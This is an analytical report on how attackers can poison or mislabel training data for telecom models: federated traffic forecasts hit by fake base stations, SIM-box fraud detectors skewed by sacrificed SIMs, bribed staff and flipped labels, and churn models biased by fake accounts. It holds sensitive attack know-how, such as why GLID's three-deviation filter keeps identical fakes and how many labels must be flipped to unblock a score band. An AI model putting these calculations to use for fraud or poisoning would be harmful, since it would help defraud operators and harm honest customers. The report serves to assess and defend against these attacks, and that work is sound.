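| FLTrust | 0.242 | 100 (cap) |
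| GLID (their own defence) | 0.211 | 72.4 |

The attack did much less damage with fewer fake stations. Under the median, the error was 0.229 when 5% of stations were fake and 0.258 when 10% were, increases of about 9% and 22%. The breaking point lies between 10% and 20%, but no values in that range were tested. The smaller errors may matter more in practice, because an operator would stop using a forecast whose error had grown several hundredfold but could mistake a 9% increase for normal variation.

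### How far to trust these results

The attack's name is misleading, because the fake stations forge model updates and do not inject traffic. The study therefore does not cover what an attacker could do by generating traffic from many phones, and the attack cannot affect a forecasting model trained centrally.

The attack also depends on the server accepting fake base stations as participants. Zhang and colleagues argue that fake stations are easy to create and a more realistic threat than hacked ones. They cite three Android emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone on a computer, and earlier work on fake participants. But an operator knows which base stations it owns and can require each one to prove its identity before it joins the training. The rogue station that Shaik and Borgaonkar built could fool phones but lacked the keys to take over their connections. It is more reasonable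 to assume that the server would accept fakes if the participants are customers' phones or equipment belonging to several companies.

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) also point out in *XFED* that fake participants must get past client verification, and they prefer to study genuine devices infected with malware. *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a federated protocol for detecting intrusions at oilfield sites, assumes that fewer than half of the sites are malicious and appears not to cover the enrolment of fake sites. That assumption fails if an attacker can enrol any number of fake sites.

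GLID (global-local inconsistency detection) did well against five older attacks, with an error of 0.211 or 0.212 under each, but it is much weaker against the new one. A likely reason is that its default version includes the fake values when it calculates each parameter's mean and standard deviation, then discards only values more than three standard deviations from the mean. Suppose the honest stations nearly agree and the fakes all send the same model, a distance D away. With 20% fakes, the mean moves 0.2D towards them, leaving them 0.8D from it, and the standard deviation becomes √(0.2 × 0.8) × D = 0.4D. The fakes are then two standard deviations from the mean, however large D is, so GLID keeps them. A three-deviation rule can catch a group of identical fakes only if they make up less than 10% of participants.

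GLID also gives less weight to values far from the mean. In the same example, this cuts the fakes' share of the result from 20% to about 6%, but an attacker can offset the reduction by increasing D.

The collapse of the median is harder to explain. If 20 of 100 values are fake, the middle value still lies between two genuine ones or equals one of them, so a single round cannot move the model far. Damage could build up over many rounds, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain how it would reach this scale. When Mouri and colleagues tested two fake-participant attacks on other kinds of data, also with 20% fakes, the attacks reduced the median's accuracy by between about 2 and 38 percentage points, which is serious but in most cases well short of collapse.

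Zhang and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 72.4 and a mean squared error of 27.5 for GLID under attack. These figures cannot both be right, because a mean squared error is never smaller than the square of the mean absolute error, here about 5,240. The results for 5% and 10% fake stations do not have this problem.

*Securing Distributed Network Digital Twin Systems Against Model Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, applies the attack to digital twins, which are software copies of parts of the network. Its main results table offers little independent confirmation, because almost every absolute error below the cap is exactly 0.070 higher than in the first paper, including the normal error (0.281 instead of 0.211) and GLID's error under attack (72.453 instead of 72.383). New experiments would be unlikely to produce such a constant difference.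 The study gives good reason to test a federated forecast against coordinated false updates, but an operator should not treat 20% as a measured safety limit.

### Defences for federated forecasts

Zheng and Li's experiments explain more clearly how robust rules fail. Their server used only ten of the 100 stations in each round. With 20 malicious stations overall, the chance that at least one of the 100 rounds would include five or more of them was over 90%, and one such round could be enough for the rules to fail. Operators therefore need to consider the attackers' share of each round as well as of the whole network.

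They got better results by first comparing the size of each update with the median size in that round, which forced the attackers to shrink their updates to pass. This check alone reduced the error for Milan internet traffic to 0.156. Adding Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several of the closest updates, reduced it to 0.116, compared with 0.110 with no attack. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a check, although their fake updates are large by design.

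Ma, Yang and Jiao (2025), in *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning*, limit the effect of size in a different way. Part of their server's calculation uses only the direction in which a participant's parameter differs from the shared one, so in that part a huge difference has no more effect than a small one. On Milan data, the root mean squared error for next-hour forecasts was 55.7 with no malicious participants, 55.5 with 10% and 59.1 with 30%. The error for next-day forecasts rose more, from 88.0 to 96.0 and then 105.2. Ma and colleagues do not specify what the malicious participants sent in this test, and they did not try Zhang and colleagues' attack, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

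*Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (Kianpisheh, Taleb and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts each device's reliability from its network traffic, rather than from its model updates, and keeps changing which devices take part in training. This could help where honest models differ so much that a false one does not stand out. It would be less useful against a hacked base station whose traffic still looks normal.

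Trusted data held by the server may be the most promising option, although the evidence conflicts. FLTrust, which uses such data, failed completely in Zhang and colleagues' study. In Mouri and colleagues' tests it was the most reliable defence, losing 2 to 9 percentage points of accuracy to their strongest attack, while the median lost 12 to 36. Those tests involved classifying images, purchases and human activity, so the results may not carry over to traffic forecasts.

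Mouri and colleagues object that a trusted dataset breaks the basic federated learning principle that the server should hold no participant's data. Ma and colleagues add that one is hard to obtain in a large system. Both objections are weaker for a single operator training across its own base stations, since it could verify the traffic records of a few sites and keep them on the server. If it can lawfully and affordably collect the other sites' records too, it could train the model centrally, so that attackers would have no chance to send false updates. It would still have to guard against altered records and real traffic sent to mislead the model.

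## How fraudsters shape the data that fraud detectors learn from

Unlike a traffic forecast, a fraud detector needs labels that mark which past SIM cards were fraudulent. People and earlier systems assign these labels, and fraudsters can influence them as well as the call records. SIM-box fraud is an example, although much of the evidence comes from companies that sell detection tools and from one former fraudster.

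### How a SIM box works and what it leaves in the records

An international call usually passes through several transit carriers, which buy and resell routes, before the last one hands it to the recipient's operator, which charges an international termination rate. *Battle of Wits* (Kouam, Viana and Tchana, 2024) explains how a dishonest carrier can avoid this rate by sending the call over the internet to a SIM box in the destination country. The SIM box then dials the recipient from one of its own SIM cards. The operator records a call between two local phones and earns only the local tariff, and the fraudsters profit from the difference.

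A SIM-box installation has three parts. Gateways contain the radio modules that connect to the mobile network, a SIM bank stores the cards, and a control server assigns cards to modules. Because the cards and modules can be in different places, a fraudster can make a SIM appear in a business district by day and a suburb at night without moving the card.

Without such precautions, SIM-box traffic looks unusual. The warning signs in GSMA's *Use of SIM Boxes to bypass interconnect communications* (2023) include a SIM that only makes outgoing calls, sends no texts, uses no data, carries a lot of traffic and makes every call from the same cell. Published detectors turn signs like these into features. Besides counting calls, contacts and cells, some detectors count a SIM's calls between midnight and 5 a.m. or how many SIMs have used the same device. Most detectors calculate these features once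 a day.

Fraudsters also know the signs. The 2015 GSMA text already describes SIM boxes that use each card for only a few hours a day, make their cards call and text one another, and report a new device identity for every call.

### Where the labels come from

Test calls provide the most reliable labels. The operator, or a company it hires, calls one of the operator's own numbers from abroad. If the call arrives from a local mobile number, a SIM box has almost certainly carried it, and the operator knows which SIM to block. GSMA notes that operators can also feed the results into detection based on call records, but warns that SIM-box operators may soon recognise the test calls if the testing system doesn't disguise them.

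Other labels come from past blocks, from analysts who review suspicious accounts, and from customers, who may complain that a relative's call from abroad showed an unknown local number. Analysts have to use judgement because some companies use similar devices lawfully, for example to connect office telephones where there is no fixed line.

All of these sources have gaps. Test calls find only the routes they happen to travel, past blocks repeat the previous detector's decisions, and analysts review only the cases that reach them.

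### Do fraudsters sacrifice some of their SIMs?

Kouam and colleagues relay a report that fraudsters deliberately let test calls expose some of their SIM cards. The fraudsters don't disguise the activity on those cards, so detecting them doesn't help the operator find the others.

They cite a 2015 technical report from LATRO Services, a company that sells SIM-box detection, and did not observe this themselves. In *Simboxes, SIM Servers and Protocol Signatures*, Priezkalns attributes the same argument to Jan Vervloet, LATRO's chief commercial officer, and links to a white paper that is probably the same report. Priezkalns's summary includes no cases or counts. LATRO's product identifies SIM boxes from the technical messages they exchange with the network, so the company had a commercial reason to point out the weaknesses of test calls.

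A second vendor makes the claim more cautiously. In Commsrisk's *Stop Simbox Fraud in Your Network with AB Handshake*, AB Handshake's chief executive, Nadejda Papernaia, writes that criminals "may even plan" to let operators detect some of their SIMs, to give the operators false confidence. AB Handshake also sells an alternative to test calls, and Papernaia offers no data either.

The tactic would be affordable. A former SIM-box operator, interviewed anonymously in Commsrisk's *Telco Corruption Fuels SIMbox Frauds*, mentioned SIMs costing $20 each and a net profit of $1,000 to $4,000 a day. Sacrificing 100 SIMs would therefore cost between half a day's and two days' profit. But the published interview describes several other ways of avoiding detection without mentioning sacrificed SIMs. The claim is plausible, but it comes only from two companies with something to sell.

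An operator could look for signs of it by comparing the SIMs that test calls expose with those it finds by a method that does not depend on calling behaviour. *SigN* (Kouam, Viana and colleagues, 2025), for instance, looks for unusual delays at the edge of the mobile network. If test calls kept finding only the crudest SIMs while the other method found better-disguised ones, the operator would have reason to distrust its labels. That pattern would not prove intent, because crude SIMs may be easier to catch.

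If fraudsters do sacrifice SIMs, they are skewing the model with correctly labelled data. The sacrificed cards really are fraudulent, but a model trained on them learns that fraud looks cruder than it is.

### What fraudsters can achieve by evasion alone

Kouam and colleagues also tested how well SIM boxes can imitate people. They reviewed 94 products from 12 manufacturers, using manuals, blog posts and video tutorials, and tried out five devices. The available settings could be combined into about 346 million strategies.

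They then built a simulator around a month of real traffic from about 21,000 customers of a large operator. They added between 50 and 200 fraudulent SIMs and tried to find them with four kinds of classifier, using features from earlier research. The fraudsters' strategies ranged from a naive one that made no attempt to imitate people to an advanced one that copied their calling times, movements and contacts.

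The table gives precision and recall for one-day observations, with 3% of incoming international calls going to the SIM box. Precision is the share of flagged SIMs that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent SIMs that the classifier flags.

| Classifier | Naive, 50 SIMs: precision / recall | Advanced, 50 SIMs: precision / recall | Advanced, 200 SIMs: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
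| Neural network | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 / 0 | 0.21 / 0.16 |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0 / 0 | 0.37 / 0.14 |
| Random forest | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0 / 0 | 0.82 / 0.64 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.92 / 0.96 | 0 / 0 | 0.88 / 0.41 |

None of the classifiers detected any of the 50 advanced SIMs. Earlier studies of detectors based on call records reported accuracies from about 83% to over 99.9%. Kouam and colleagues consider these figures overestimates because the studies rarely report how sophisticated the fraud in their data was.

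Such SIMs can still be detected. The zeros came from tests with fifty cards among 21,000 customers, which gave the classifier very few examples to learn from. With 200 cards, the random forest found 64% of them. Extending the observation period from a day to a week also improved detection notably. Imitating people also forced the SIM box to refuse most of the international calls sent to it under the advanced settings, because each card could make only a limited number of calls and none at night.

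Imitating only part of human behaviour could backfire. When the simulated SIMs copied people's calling habits but stayed in one place, a large group of them became easy to detect. Kouam and colleagues conclude that movement is the hardest behaviour to fake. However, their traffic data had no usable locations, so they used the same mobility model to generate the movements of both the honest customers and the advanced fraudsters' gateways. That may have made the two groups look more alike than they would in a real city.

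A fraudster could instead spread the calls over a very large number of SIM cards, making only a few on each. Some gangs have enough cards to do this. ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims* reports that police seized 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 active SIM cards from one group, though that group used its cards to create fake online accounts, not to divert calls.

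All of the simulated attacks are evasion attacks. The simulator recorded correctly which SIMs were fraudulent, and the fraudsters changed only how their SIMs behaved. A real operator has no such record, so every fraudulent SIM that evades the detector can also end up in the training data mislabelled as legitimate.

### How missed fraud becomes a false label

An operator rarely checks the SIMs that its detector does not flag, so those SIMs keep the default label "legitimate". The operator therefore learns the truth mainly about cases that resemble fraud it already knows. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

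Suppose that 1,000 SIM-box cards are active in a month, of which 700 are naive and 300 are advanced enough to imitate people well. The operator finds 95% of the naive cards and 5% of the advanced ones, or 665 + 15 = 680 cards. The other 320 enter the training data as legitimate. They include 285 of the 300 advanced cards, so the next model learns that imitating people in this way is nearly always innocent.

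A new model that flagged all 680 known cards would appear to have 100% recall in the operator's own statistics, although its true recall could be as low as 68%. Papernaia argues that the industry underestimates SIM-box fraud because it confuses the fraud it has detected with all the fraud that occurs.

Sacrificed SIMs would make the statistics even more misleading. If the fraudsters added 300 naive cards, the operator would catch 285 of them, and its monthly total would rise by 42%, from 680 to 965. The 285 undetected advanced cards would keep operating. According to Papernaia, operators' contracts with detection companies normally require a certain number of SIM-box detections each month, and sacrificed cards would help a company meet that target.

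Banks have a similar problem with payment cards. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) describes investigators who can check only a few alerts each day. Labels for the remaining transactions arrive much later, after customers have had time to dispute a charge. The researchers trained one classifier on the investigators' answers and another on the delayed labels, then combined them. This produced more precise alerts than pooling all the data.

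That solution depends on the late labels being fairly complete. Cardholders have a good reason to report a charge they did not make, but a SIM box takes money from the operator, and the person who answers the call may notice nothing wrong. A missed SIM box may therefore stay labeled as legitimate indefinitely. Random audits of unflagged SIMs can supply some of the missing fraud labels.

### Flipping labels compared with adding records

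Missed fraud creates false labels as a by-product. An attacker who can influence the operator's decisions can also create them on purpose, and may need few of them.

Suppose a detector gives 1,000 SIMs roughly the same risk score, and 600 of them are fraudulent and correctly labelled. The operator blocks all the SIMs in this score band if at least half are labelled "fraud". An attacker wants the operator to unblock the whole band.

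The attacker has to change 101 fraud labels to "legitimate" to unblock the band. Changing 100 leaves 500 fraud labels out of 1,000, which is exactly half, so the band stays blocked. Changing one more lowers the share to 49.9%.

Adding new SIMs labelled "legitimate" takes more effort. After 200 additions, 600 of the 1,200 labels are "fraud", which is exactly half, so it takes 201 to get below the limit.

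More generally, if a band has n SIMs and f fraud labels, and the operator blocks it when the fraud share is at least t, the attacker needs:

- more than f − tn flipped labels, or
- more than (f − tn) / t added legitimate labels.

Flipping takes fewer changes than adding because each flip removes a fraud label without making the band larger. Adding takes 1/t times as many changes, or twice as many when the limit t is one half. If the operator blocked bands with a fraud share of 30% or more, the attacker would need 301 flips or 1,001 additions.

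Which method is easier depends on more than the numbers. Anyone who can obtain SIM cards can add records, but the new cards have to behave like the fraudulent ones and still get the label "legitimate". If the operator already blocks the band automatically, it will probably block the new cards too. Adding records is therefore more useful while a fraud pattern is still new, when it can keep the band from reaching the limit.

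Flipping a label requires influence over the person or system that assigns it. The former SIM-box operator told Commsrisk of three cases in which he had paid fraud-prevention staff to leave his SIMs running. Morrow, the consultant who interviewed him, wrote in a follow-up article, *SIMbox Bribery*, that the price was $1,000 a month for each member of the fraud team. The former operator also said he was willing to spend up to 40% of his profit on keeping his SIMs in service.

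This is the most direct account of fraudsters influencing an operator's verdicts, but it comes from one anonymous person who was trying to sell his expertise to operators. It also doesn't show whether any operator trained a model on the SIMs he paid to protect. If one did, the bribes added false labels to the training data as well as protecting the SIMs at the time.

A commenter on the interview, whose company makes test calls, offered some indirect support. The company found much more SIM-box traffic when it tested with SIMs it had bought itself than with SIMs the operator had supplied. Somebody inside the operator may have leaked the test numbers, although fraudsters could have learned to recognise them from experience.

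Honest staff can also assign false labels. Priezkalns describes a risk that convincing imitation will lead fraud managers to put SIM-box cards on a whitelist of numbers that the detector should ignore. Fraudsters could also exploit appeals. GSMA tells operators to have procedures for compensating customers whose numbers they wrongly deactivate, and fraudsters could pose as such customers. If the operator restores a SIM after a false appeal and updates its records to match, it changes a correct fraud label to "legitimate". Fraudsters may or may not do this, but an operator can check how many of its "legitimate" labels came from appeals and whitelists, and who approved them.

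### Why overall accuracy hides the damage

The score-band attack is a form of subpopulation poisoning, so it doesn't change the model's decisions outside the band. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced subpopulation poisoning. In the paper, the attacker can add training examples but doesn't know the model's parameters or its exact training data. The attacker has similar data and enough computing power to train a comparable model.

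The attacker first finds a group, either by matching particular features or by letting an algorithm cluster similar cases. In the simplest version of the attack, they then add mislabeled examples from that group to the training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, 126 added examples caused a 74% error rate in one group, while accuracy on other images stayed about the same. In a face-recognition dataset, 29 examples raised one group's error by 50%.

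A fraudster has an advantage in choosing the group because the settings of a SIM box largely determine how its cards behave. The fraudster therefore knows which pattern the model has to misjudge. Once the operator has trained the model on the false labels, the fraudster doesn't need to disguise new cards that follow that pattern.

The attack in the score-band example would be hard to detect from an accuracy figure. Before the attack, the operator blocks all 1,000 SIMs in the band, 400 of them wrongly. Afterwards it lets them all through, which is wrong for the other 600. The attack therefore adds 200 errors, which lowers accuracy among a million SIMs by 0.02 percentage points.

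Recall on fraud would show the damage more clearly. If the network has 5,000 fraudulent SIMs and the operator was catching 4,500 of them, losing the 600 in this band reduces recall from 90% to 78%. But the operator needs true labels to calculate recall correctly, and the attacker has changed some of them. Measuring recall separately for each pattern of behaviour would make the loss in this band obvious, if the operator has some examples whose labels the attacker could not change.

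Common defences had limited success in Jagielski and colleagues' tests. Several discard examples that look unusual or that the model fits poorly, but the added examples came from ordinary-looking groups. The researchers also proved that, under certain assumptions, models that classify each case by its close neighbours are inherently vulnerable. A rule that counts the labels in a score band works in much the same way. Models that draw on more distant cases may be harder to skew, though the neural networks in the experiments were vulnerable too.

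These experiments used images, film reviews and census records, not telecommunications data. Kouam and colleagues used an operator's traffic but did not flip any labels. Neither study shows how many false labels would noticeably degrade an operator's own fraud model. The operator could measure this by flipping labels in a copy of its training data, one group of similar SIMs at a time, and retraining the model after each change.

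### Gangs that attack detectors together

Some detectors examine the connections between accounts as well as each account's behaviour. They represent accounts as points in a graph, with lines between those that interact, and a graph neural network learns which patterns of connection suggest fraud. In a mobile network, the lines could represent calls.

In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) studied gangs that try to get their fraudulent accounts classified as harmless. The paper's attack adds new accounts to the graph and generates all their features and connections at once, so that they fit together. It also chooses how many connections each new account has, whereas most earlier methods gave every new account the same number. It outperformed earlier attacks of this kind on five real-world graphs.

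The graphs covered spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud, so the results do not show how well the attack would work on call records. SIM boxes already do something similar, though, when they make their cards call and text one another, creating connections between accounts the fraudster controls. Connections with honest customers would be harder to fake, because those customers would have to take part.

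The attack is mainly camouflage, so it counts as evasion, but the accounts it hides could also be wrongly labelled legitimate in training data, as missed SIMs are.

### False spam reports that harm innocent numbers

False labels can also make honest customers look like fraudsters. False nuisance-call reports can get an honest business's number blocked even if no model is retrained.

The harm can spread beyond the target if the operator uses the reports as training labels. In a group of 200 numbers that make many short calls to different people, 60 might belong to spammers and 140 to honest businesses, such as clinics that remind patients of appointments. The spam share is 30%, so a model that blocks such groups when the share reaches 50% would not block this one.

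Suppose the operator labels a number as spam after 20 reports. An attacker who files 20 false reports against each of 40 honest businesses raises the spam labels to 100 out of 200. The retrained model blocks the whole group, including 100 honest businesses that nobody has reported. The attack takes 800 reports, which might be easy for someone with thousands of fake accounts but difficult for someone with a few friends. The example is invented, and a real model would probably use other features to separate clinics from spammers, so the attacker might need many more reports.

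People can also report the wrong number in good faith. GSMA notes that callers using an office telephone exchange can fake the number they display if the fixed network allows it. If a spammer displays a clinic's number, people who receive the nuisance call will report the clinic. Limiting how many reports each account can file does not prevent this.

Operators can compare reports with their own call records, which an email provider or app store cannot do. If the person who filed the report received no call from the accused number, the report is false or mistaken. If they received a call but the accused number's operator has no record of it, someone has probably faked the number. The second check requires the other operator's cooperation when the two numbers are on different networks. An attacker can still pass both checks by provoking real calls, for example by asking a business to ring back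 and then reporting the call as spam.

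## How false accounts and retention offers bias churn models

The labels for a churn model depend on what the operator counts as leaving, and fake accounts, customers who bluff about leaving and the operator's own retention offers can all change who appears to have left. The labels look more objective than fraud labels because the operator can wait to see which customers leave instead of relying on an investigator's verdict.

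### From label to offer

Contract customers leave by cancelling, often while porting their number (moving it to another operator), whereas prepaid customers usually stop paying. In *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026), Mismar, Saleh and colleagues built a model for an operator with tens of millions of prepaid subscribers and counted a customer as lost after 180 days without a top-up. The choice of rule matters. In *Behavioral Modeling for Churn Prediction* (2015), a strict inactivity rule counted 26% of a South Asian operator's prepaid subscribers as lost. The same study also measured churn as the share of days without activity, which doesn't classify customers as having left or stayed.

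The label always comes later than the data used to predict it. Mismar and colleagues might use a customer's behaviour from July to December to predict whether they will be lost between January and March. *Prediction Modeling and Analysis for Telecom Customer Churn in Two Months* (2019) describes a model for China Unicom that used data up to the current month to predict who would leave two months later, so the company had the month in between to act.

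Mismar and colleagues used about 800 features from billing, customer care and the network. Customer tenure and the amount recently paid were among the strongest predictors. An index of service quality, which combines measures such as video quality and buffering delay, ranked second. Other network measurements made up 65% of the features but none of the top ten.

In Mismar and colleagues' design, a high churn score can trigger an offer through the operator's online shop or customer portal. *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017) calls this a proactive campaign. In a reactive campaign, the company waits until a customer asks to leave. Proactive campaigns waste many offers. In one prediction tournament the paper cites, about 2% of all customers left, compared with roughly 4% of the tenth that the models rated most at risk, so about 96% of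 that group would have stayed without an offer.

### Fake accounts opened for commission

Dealers who earn a commission on each new customer have an incentive to create fictitious customers. In 2025 Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, fined Vodafone €15 million for failing to monitor its partner agencies properly after malicious agency employees created fictitious contracts, among other frauds. Such agencies usually work on commission, according to heise online's *BfDI record fines*. The BfDI did not report how many contracts were fictitious, or whether any of them entered a churn model's training data.

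*Dealers Fraud*, an undated product page from the fraud-detection software vendor Mobileum, warns that fake activations can at first look like customer churn, but it gives no figures.

Some false accounts may last much longer. The Mobile Report (2026), a news site that follows T-Mobile, reported on a Reddit post about accounts that one person in New York had set up illegitimately, potentially for over a decade. This is weak evidence. False accounts that stay open for years would bias a churn model the other way, by making similar customers look loyal.

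Fraudsters' accounts can have the same effect as a dealer's. If the operator blocks a SIM-box card and its billing system records the card as a lost customer, the churn model trains on a false example of churn.

There is good evidence that dealers create fictitious accounts, but the only evidence that operators mistake them for churn is a vendor's remark. Dealers do this to earn commission, so any resulting bias in the churn model is unintentional.

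### How 1,000 fake accounts can take a retention budget

Suppose a segment has 10,000 real customers and loses 300 of them, or 3%. Dealers add 1,000 fake accounts, all of which lapse. The operator now counts 1,300 losses among 11,000 accounts, an apparent churn rate of 11.8%. It therefore ranks this segment above another whose true rate is 8%, and gives it the retention budget that the other segment should have received.

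If the second segment also has 10,000 customers, 800 of them would leave. If an offer persuades a quarter of would-be leavers to stay, spending the budget on the second segment would have kept 200 customers, but spending it on the first keeps only 75. The operator therefore loses 125 more real customers because of the fake accounts, in addition to the commissions.

Far fewer fake accounts would have changed the ranking. If a segment has N real customers and a true churn rate r, lifting its apparent rate above t takes more than N × (t − r) / (1 − t) fake accounts that lapse. Here, 10,000 × 0.05 / 0.92 is about 543.5, so 544 accounts would have been enough.

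The size of the error depends on how the operator prepares its data:

| How the operator counts | Apparent losses | Accounts | Apparent churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers only | 300 | 10,000 | 3.0% |
| Inactivity label, all fake accounts included | 1,300 | 11,000 | 11.8% |
| Inactivity label, 800 fake accounts dropped as too new | 500 | 10,200 | 4.9% |
| Porting label, all fake accounts included | 300 | 11,000 | 2.7% |

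The last row shows the opposite bias. Nobody ports the number of a fake account, so a model that counts only ported numbers as churn treats all 1,000 fake accounts as loyal customers.

The third row resembles a common filter. Mismar and colleagues drop subscribers who have been with the operator for less than 30 days, because there is too little data on them. The China Unicom model includes only customers who have been active for three months in a row. Neither filter was designed to stop fraud, but both would remove the shortest-lived fake accounts. They would not remove fake accounts that a dealer keeps active for longer. Some dealers have a reason to do this, because their operator takes back the commission on accounts that lapse early. An account kept active long enough to secure the commission may also pass the filter.

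A model that scores each customer separately may be less biased than these segment averages suggest. Fake accounts often have little real usage, and a model with usage features can learn to treat them as a separate group. The bias still affects real customers who resemble the fakes, such as recent customers on the same tariff who rarely use their phones. Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues recommend reporting retention separately for each acquisition channel when rates differ between channels. This would also reveal a dealer whose customers nearly all disappear, although they were not writing about fraud.

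### Customers who pretend to leave

Customers who threaten to cancel often get a discount. Android Authority's *Thinking of leaving T-Mobile* (2025) relayed reports that T-Mobile was giving some of them $10 to $20 off their monthly bill for six months, though it found no official change of policy. According to an Emerald Publishing article, the Malaysian operator Maxis quietly offered cheaper deals to customers who asked to move their number elsewhere. Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues warn that customers learn to expect such rewards, which makes reactive campaigns harder to sustain.

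Switching rules affect when an operator learns that a customer may leave. Capponi, Corrocher and Zirulia (2020), in *Personalized pricing for customer retention*, contrast the UK and Italy. In the UK, customers who want to keep their number must ask their current operator for a porting code, so the operator learns of their intention while it can still respond. In Italy, the current operator learns only after the customer has signed with a rival. A British customer can therefore bluff just by requesting a code, and the churn model may use that request as a feature.

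Suppose 1,000 customers request a code and 600 of them leave. A model will learn that a customer who requests a code has a 60% risk of leaving. If another 1,000 customers request codes only to get a discount, and all of them stay, the apparent risk falls to 30%. The model will then underestimate the risk for customers who request a code because they intend to leave.

The bias reverses if the operator uses the request itself as the churn label, perhaps because it arrives before the final outcome. Bargain hunters then count as leavers, and the retrained model directs more offers to people like them.

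The evidence that customers bluff about leaving to get discounts is believable but mostly anecdotal. Bluffers are hard to count because a customer who accepts an offer and stays looks the same in the data whether or not they really planned to leave. No published study seems to have measured how bluffing affects a churn model. Bluffers want a discount and probably don't care how their behavior affects later models.

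### Altered quality and complaint data

Someone could also change the records that describe a customer's experience. Capponi and colleagues cite earlier research in which complaints and dropped calls affected how likely customers were to leave, and Mismar and colleagues' model relied heavily on its quality index. False values in such records could therefore affect churn predictions.

Falsified customer records could do damage in two ways. If an intruder changes the records of current customers just before the model scores them, the operator makes retention offers to the wrong people. This is evasion rather than skewing. If the false records enter the training data, they can weaken a real pattern. For example, if the records of many contented customers falsely show bad service, and those customers stay, the model learns that bad service has little effect on churn and stops flagging customers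 who really do get bad service.

Some of these records would be harder to exploit than others. Mismar and colleagues add to each subscriber's record the network measurements from the site where that subscriber starts the most sessions. Falsifying one site's measurements could affect thousands of customers, but those measurements had little influence on the predictions. The quality index had much more influence, but it comes from each subscriber's own measurements, so an attacker would have to alter many individual records or the system that calculates the index.

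This is the most speculative of the possible causes. Chiejina and colleagues' malicious xApp rewrote stored KPIs, but nobody appears to have extended such an attack to a churn model.

### No documented attack and no published test

There seems to be no documented case of a deliberate attack on an operator's churn model. That is only weak reassurance, since an operator might not notice such an attack and would have little reason to publicise it.

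There also appear to be no published poisoning tests on churn data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a general survey, covers attacks on models for tasks such as image classification, malware detection and trajectory prediction. Label flipping would work on a churn model in principle, as it does on other classifiers, but nobody seems to have measured how many false accounts or flipped labels it would take to bias the model.

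Such a test would be easy to run, but a poor choice of data could make it misleading. Mismar and colleagues note that most recent churn studies use small public datasets, typically one from IBM. *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn* (2026) points out that the IBM dataset and another popular one, Maven, are fictional and were made for teaching. Three others, Cell2Cell, Iranian and Orange, come from real operators and would be a better starting point, although none represents operators in general. An operator could get a more useful answer by adding simulated fake accounts to a copy of its own data and counting how many real customers gain or lose an offer.

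### When a successful offer looks like an attack

The best-understood bias in churn models comes from the operator's own retention offers, not from an attacker. If an offer persuades a customer to stay, the operator records that the customer stayed. The next model trains on that label and rates similar customers as low risk, so it stops recommending the offers that worked.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 similar customers would leave if the operator did nothing, and retention offers would halve that number. The operator makes offers to any group with a predicted churn risk of at least 15%.

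1. The first model trains on data from before any offers and predicts a risk of 20%. The operator makes the offers, and only 100 customers leave.
2. The second model trains on that result and predicts 10%. The operator stops the offers, and 200 leave.
3. The third model predicts 20% again, and the cycle restarts.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed this problem mathematically, mainly for healthcare, in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They showed that repeated retraining can settle on a score that reflects the effect of the interventions it prompted, or alternate indefinitely between two values, as in this example. They also proved that a better training method can produce worse results in use.

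A medical case shows how dangerous the mistake can be. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia, meant to identify patients who could safely be treated at home. It rated patients with asthma as low risk because they had often done well in the past. They had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care, which they would have lost if doctors had followed the model.

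In the churn example, an attacker who changed 100 labels from "left" to "stayed" would produce the same training labels as the successful offers did. The operator can tell the two cases apart only if it has a reliable record of who received an offer. It could also measure customers' underlying risk of leaving by using a control group that receives no offer.

### Why risk differs from response

Some retention offers increase churn, although the cycle above assumes that they reduce it. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports a randomised experiment with 64,147 customers of a South American mobile operator. The operator phoned 54,089 of them to recommend a more expensive plan that would have saved them money on their past usage, and offered $15 of extra credit a month for three months if they switched. It did not contact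 the other 10,058. Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers in the group assigned to be phoned left, compared with 6.4% of the others, so the campaign drove away about 1,900 customers.

The researchers suggest that the call broke some customers' habit of staying and drew their attention to how much they had been overspending. Retraining on these results would create a different loop from the one Liley and colleagues studied. Customers who received calls would look more likely to leave than they were, so the next model could recommend more calls to people like them.

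Other retention campaigns have worked better. Capponi and colleagues found that offers were fairly effective among customers of a large Italian operator, though the operator had not chosen the recipients at random.

A churn score estimates how likely a customer is to leave. To spend its budget well, the operator needs to know how much an offer would change that likelihood, which marketers call uplift:

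uplift = chance of leaving without the offer − chance of leaving with it

One group of customers might have a 60% chance of leaving, which an offer would cut to 58%, while another has a 20% chance, which the same offer would cut to 8%. A churn model ranks the first group higher, even though 100 offers would save two customers there and 12 in the second group.

Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, tested this idea in two field studies. In one, a mobile operator in the Middle East texted customers an offer of extra credit when they topped up. The method starts with a pilot in which a random half of the customers receive the offer. A model then learns which kinds of customer respond, and the company targets similar customers in the rest of its base. According to a 2023 summary by the American Marketing Association's award committee, choosing customers by response instead of risk reduced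 churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave increased churn.

*A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) gives a similar example. A mobile provider with annual churn of 9% sent an offer to all its customers, and churn rose to 10%. When it targeted only the 30% of customers chosen by an uplift model, churn fell to 7.8%. These seem to be before-and-after figures, so other changes may have contributed.

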